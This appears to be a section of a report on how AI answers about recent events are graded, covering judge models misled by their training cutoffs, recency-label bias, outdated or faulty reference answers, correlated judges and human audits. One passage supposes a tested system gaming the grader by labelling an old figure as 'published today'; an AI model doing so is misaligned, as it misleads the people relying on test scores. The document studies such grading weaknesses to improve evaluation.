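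If a claim still cannot be verified, the grader may only be able to judge whether the system's wording fits its evidence. "The town engineer put the cost at $180,000" is too confident if the system found only an anonymous forum post. "A forum post gives $180,000, but I couldn't confirm it" matches that evidence, but would be too cautious if the engineer's report were online. Ozturk and Aydiner propose measuring both overconfidence and excessive caution. Where possible, the grader should compare the wording with the search log, because the system may have read a page that has since disappeared.

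A neutral question to a local source, such as "Did the engineer estimate the cost of a new roof?", is better than "Was it $180,000?", which invites a polite yes. The grader should record who answered and when, and confirm that the answer applies to the date of the model's reply. If nobody can answer by a fixed deadline, the grader should leave the claim marked unverifiable and note what information is missing.

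Testers can't phone a town clerk about every claim, but they can call about a random sample. Suppose they settle 20 of system B's 58 unverifiable claims this way and find that 15 are true and 5 false. B's lower bound rises from 40% to 55%, and its upper bound falls from 98% to 93%. If the other 38 claims are true at the same rate, B made about 84 true claims out of 100, with a margin of error of about 9. Checking only the most suspicious claims would narrow the bounds just as much but wouldn't support an estimate for the rest.

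## Errors made by graders

Judge models grade most large tests of recent facts, and they have training cutoffs too. Suppose a judge with an April 2026 cutoff grades a reply about the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that a counterexample settled in July 2026 for three or more dimensions. The reply and the reference answer both give the new result, but the judge learned in training that nobody had found a counterexample. If it grades from what it learned, it will mark the correct reply wrong. It could also accept an outdated reply that contradicts the reference answer.

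### The swapped-reference experiment

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving judge models reference answers that contradicted what the models had learned. They took about 1,000 questions from each of three static question sets and 452 from the August 2025 version of FreshQA. They replaced each reference answer with a false one, then had GPT-4o write two full-sentence replies, one matching the original answer and one matching the false one.

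In a random swap, the new reference was an answer of the same type, such as a number or a person, taken from another question in the same set. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. For a question about what Iceland is made of, it replaced "volcanoes" with "glaciers". The researchers kept only replacements that conflicted with the judges' knowledge, and checked the items by hand.

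Each question gives four pairings of reference and reply. One question was how many campuses the University of California has, and the random swap changed 10 to 126.

| Reference given to the judge | Reply | Grade the judge should give |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | "There are 10" | Correct |
| 10 | "There are 126" | Incorrect |
| 126 | "There are 126" | Correct |
| 126 | "There are 10" | Incorrect |

The thirteen judges were three OpenAI models, three Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. They all used SimpleQA's grading instructions. The accuracy gap is a judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. A judge that ignored the reference and graded from its own correct knowledge would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones.

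The table shows results, in percentages, for seven of the judges on FreshQA with random swaps. The last two columns split the swapped-reference score into its two pairings.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Accepted the matching reply | Rejected the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 64.3 | 34.6 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.1 | 69.7 | 50.8 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
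| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 73.4 | 53.2 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 97.3 | 86.8 | 96.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 97.7 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.1 | 98.5 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o rejected almost two-thirds of the replies that matched the reference it was given. It also rejected most of the original answers, so it wasn't simply grading from memory. The three reasoning models in the table, which work through a problem before answering, nearly always accepted the matching reply but sometimes accepted the original answer too. In a test of recent facts, a judge like GPT-4o would mark down systems that found the new facts, and a judge like the small Qwen reasoning model would give marks to systems that missed them.

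Lee and colleagues offer good evidence that the judges' own knowledge causes these errors. When they swapped in an answer that the judge had given, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. The gap was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

### Does the conclusion hold for reasoning models?

In Lee and colleagues' tests, swapped references lowered GPT-5's accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. For GPT-5, this doesn't support their conclusion that all the judges lose substantial accuracy and that greater model capacity doesn't cure the problem. The two versions of Qwen3 30B are the same size, but on FreshQA the ordinary one lost 28.4 points and the reasoning one lost 3.8.

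Reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, though. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, the small Qwen reasoning model fell from 98.3% to 58.3% with random swaps. It accepted the original answer 76% of the time when the reference answer was different. The larger Qwen reasoning model fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. A tester therefore has to check the particular judge rather than assume that any reasoning model will grade reliably.

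Telling an ordinary model to reason is less effective. When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step, its gap on FreshQA shrank from 8.4 to 2.1 points for plausible swaps but grew from 32.8 to 35.0 for random ones. In one case, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and that the real answer was Shere Khan, so it rejected the reply that matched the reference. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference helped more with random swaps but still left a gap of 21.5 points.

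Newer models may still have related problems. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) told six models to answer questions using only a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned than when the passage agreed with it. The paper suggests that judges built on the most advanced models may be more biased. But answering questions from a passage is a different task from comparing a reply with a reference, and GPT-5's results suggest that the comparison is easier.

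### How closely do the swaps resemble real news?

Randomly swapping the reference answer is a poor way to simulate a change in the world, since no real change would give the University of California 126 campuses. A judge that rejects such a reference may even help the tester, because the reference is wrong. Lee and colleagues reply that the judge should follow the reference however odd it looks. That is reasonable for the experiment, but in practice the tester would want the judge to report the conflict instead of silently changing the grade.

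Most real changes resemble the plausible swaps, since a new mayor is usually a local politician and a new tax rate is usually a similar number. With plausible swaps on FreshQA, GPT-4o lost 8.4 points, GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 and every other judge lost 2.0 or less. The gap was also small for FreshQA's fast-changing questions, probably because judges know those answers less well. So the 33-point drop exaggerates the risk for most news questions.

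The risk is greatest when a long-established fact suddenly changes. A judge's training data probably contained little about who runs the fictional town of Alder Creek, so the judge has little basis for rejecting a new name. But the data included thousands of pages describing the Jacobian conjecture as open, so the judge may reject a reply that says otherwise. The capture of a sitting president is also less plausible than most of GPT-5's invented answers, so a judge might treat it more like a random swap. Researchers could test this by collecting real reversals from after a judge's cutoff and having the judge grade correct and outdated replies to each.

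### Answers labelled as recent

An answer's apparent date can also bias a judge. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had judges choose the better of two replies to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers added a sentence with invented dates, stating that one reply was written "recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". GPT-4o chose the first reply in 72% of 100 pairs when that reply had the 2025 label, and in 42% when the labels were reversed on the same replies. Its explanations never mentioned the dates.

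*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same preference in six judges. On the Reddit questions, reversing the labels changed the rate at which the judge chose the first reply. The change was 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 for GPT-4o and 37 for Llama 3 70B. With pairs of short stories, where a date has even less bearing on quality, the change ranged from 9 points to 71 (Claude 3 Haiku).

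On the Reddit questions, Gemma 3 27B cited the label in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but both still favoured the newer reply by more than 30 points. The other four judges never cited it. On the stories, no judge cited it in more than 5% of its explanations. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to look for this bias.

Newer models have replaced all of these judges, and a 75-year difference is extreme. Choosing between two replies also leaves more room for bias than checking one against a reference answer. For a news question, a newer source is often better evidence. But a system could earn marks by writing "according to a report published today" above an old figure. A tester can check for this by adding and removing such phrases and seeing whether the grades change.

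### When the reference answer is faulty

Even a judge that follows the reference perfectly will give wrong grades if the reference is wrong. In their study of chatbots and BBC News, Suzgun and colleagues found several kinds of fault that had passed their automatic checks.

| Fault | What the source gave | What the test used |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded figure | "About six million viewers", where a calculated average gives 4.95 million | Six million |
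| Limit turned into an exact figure | "Less than C$5m" | C$5m |
| Dropped qualifier | "More than 34%" | 34% |
| Article differs from the standard figure | A border of 2,500 miles, usually given as 4,096 km | 2,500 miles |
| Duplicate options | One correct answer | The same text under two letters |

The border between India and Bangladesh is usually given as 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles, so the article had only rounded the figure. But the two figures matched different answer options, and a chatbot that looked up the official length would be marked wrong. The viewer figure is harder to explain, because 4.95 million rounds to five million, not six.

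The researchers corrected four questions: two with duplicate options, one whose explanation didn't match its answer, and one with stray text in the answer field. Six chatbots answered each question, so these faults affected at most 24 of the 12,600 grades. The researchers scored the ambiguous questions as written, and describe the combined effect as limited but "not negligible". Faults like these matter most near the top of the ranking, where Gemini 3 Flash led Grok 4 by only about 13 questions.

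Writers can prevent many of these errors by storing the source's exact wording beside the reference answer. For a number, they should also record the unit and the range they will accept. If the source gives "less than C$5m", a question about the exact amount has no correct answer.

### When the reference answer expires

A reference answer can also go out of date before a grader uses it. Suppose a tester wrote the question "Who is Alder Creek's deputy mayor?" in September 2026, with Dana Whitlock as the reference answer. Whitlock won the mayoral election in October, so a system that names the new deputy mayor in November is correct but gets no credit.

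In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers in five popular static benchmarks from 2017 to 2023. They selected questions whose answers can change, searched the web for current answers and compared them with the benchmarks' reference answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions no longer matched. One benchmark still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it. GPT-4o mini lost marks for giving an up-to-date answer on 17–24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

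These percentages are probably too high. Annotators who checked a sample of the automatic searches judged only 89.5% of the retrieved answers accurate. The 64% figure comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Random answers would match the reference about half the time, so a 64% mismatch rate suggests that the search or the comparison often failed.

An outdated reference answer is especially hard to notice if the judge is out of date too. If the reference lists China as the most populous country and the judge learned the same, the judge will mark the correct answer, India, as wrong. Unless the question gives a fixed date, the tester should recheck the reference on the day the systems answer and grade replies against that day's facts, even if the grading happens weeks later.

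### Do several judges help?

A common precaution is to use several judges and see whether they agree. Suzgun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro grade 850 replies without answer options. The three gave the same grade to 805 of them, or 94.7%. Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for several graders, was 0.915 out of 1.

That is good evidence that the grades don't depend much on which of the three models did the grading, but not that the grades are right, because all three models saw the same reference answers and may have learned the same outdated facts. The researchers note that agreement between the models can't replace checking against human grades, which they plan to do later.

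Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges share their mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If *k* judges make mistakes with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. In the 319 cases where all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

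Another study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), finds that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the instructions or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both results come from tasks where people often disagree too. Matching a name with a reference answer is much easier, so the error rates won't carry over to news tests. Caution is still warranted because models trained on similar web pages up to similar dates are likely to share outdated facts.

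A human reviewer can start with the 45 replies on which the BBC study's judges disagreed. The reviewer should also check some of the 805 on which they agreed, because any errors the judges shared would be there.

### Yes-or-no questions and a computed score

A tester can also leave the judge less room for interpretation. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tested models on Bangladeshi customs rules, which change often, so the correct answer depends on the date. Three judges answered fixed yes-or-no questions about each free-form reply. For each date in the reference answer, they checked whether the reply gave it and whether the reply contradicted it. They also checked whether the reply agreed with the reference in meaning. A program then calculated the score from the majority answer to each question.

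When the reference answer contains one date, a reply without that date scores 0. A reply with the date scores 0.5, or 1 if its meaning is also right. Suppose the question is what Alder Creek's council agreed to pay for the old cannery and when, and the reference answer is "$1.34 million, on 17 November 2026". A reply of "$1.34 million, on 18 November" scores 0, but "$2 million, on 17 November" scores 0.5. This rule suits a test of whether models find the right version of a law, but a news test might reasonably give the amount more weight.

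The judges agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 to 0.86, and two customs experts who regraded the replies agreed with them 94.2% of the time on average. The main advantage of the fixed questions is that a reader can see which judgement lost a reply marks and recalculate the score under a different rule. Sobhani and colleagues don't report how the same judges would have done with ordinary grading instructions, so it isn't clear how much the fixed questions improved accuracy. The questions also don't prevent grading errors when the reference date is wrong.

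### Giving the judge dated sources

A judge that can read the source doesn't have to rely on its memory. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with the numbered documents that define internet standards. Each answer cited one document as the standard on a certain date, and the judge had to notice if a newer document had replaced it by then. The judge received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other.

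In some runs the judge also received a line from a record of which documents were still in force. With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old documents as current. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Dated texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
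|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The dated texts were enough for the two best judges to catch nearly every error, but an incomplete record made them miss errors they could otherwise catch. GPT-4o did the opposite in the swapped-reference experiment, where it relied too much on its own knowledge. A likely reason is that few models know well which internet standard replaced which.

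The warning led GPT-5.5 to wrongly object to 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it trusted the record. Giving judges an option to report conflicts between the record and the texts helped less than one might expect. Gemini used this option for 14 of the 24 citations, but the other three judges each used it for at most three.

An expired reference answer causes much the same problem as a record with a missing entry. Someone testing models on news could save the dated articles with each question and warn the judge that the reference may be out of date. A person would then have to check the judge's objections to the reference, since some will be false alarms.

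### Human audits

Checking a sample of grades by hand is the most direct test of a judge. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice deaths and changes of office that happened after their training cutoffs. One of its authors regraded 800 replies, half of which the judge had accepted and half rejected, without seeing the judge's decisions. The author and the judge disagreed on only six. This is better evidence about grading replies on real recent events than the artificial swaps provide, and it suggests that a judge with clear criteria can grade such replies very accurately. But the author used the same criteria as the judge, so the audit would not reveal a fault in the criteria.

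Audits sometimes find more errors. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human graders on 50 replies and found that GPT-4o agreed with the people less (a kappa of 0.79) than the people agreed with each other (0.90). In one case the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The tested model had been given a deliberately absurd passage and repeated its advice to apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it had been asked only whether the reply matched the reference.

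If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen grades and finds no mistakes, the judge's true error rate could still be about 3%, which is larger than the gap between many leading models. Errors caused by a judge's outdated knowledge will also be concentrated in the few questions about well-known facts that changed after its cutoff. A random sample may contain hardly any of these questions, so the reviewer should sample them separately. For each one, the reviewer should read the dated source before looking at the reference answer, because comparing the reply only with the reference would repeat any mistake the reference contains.
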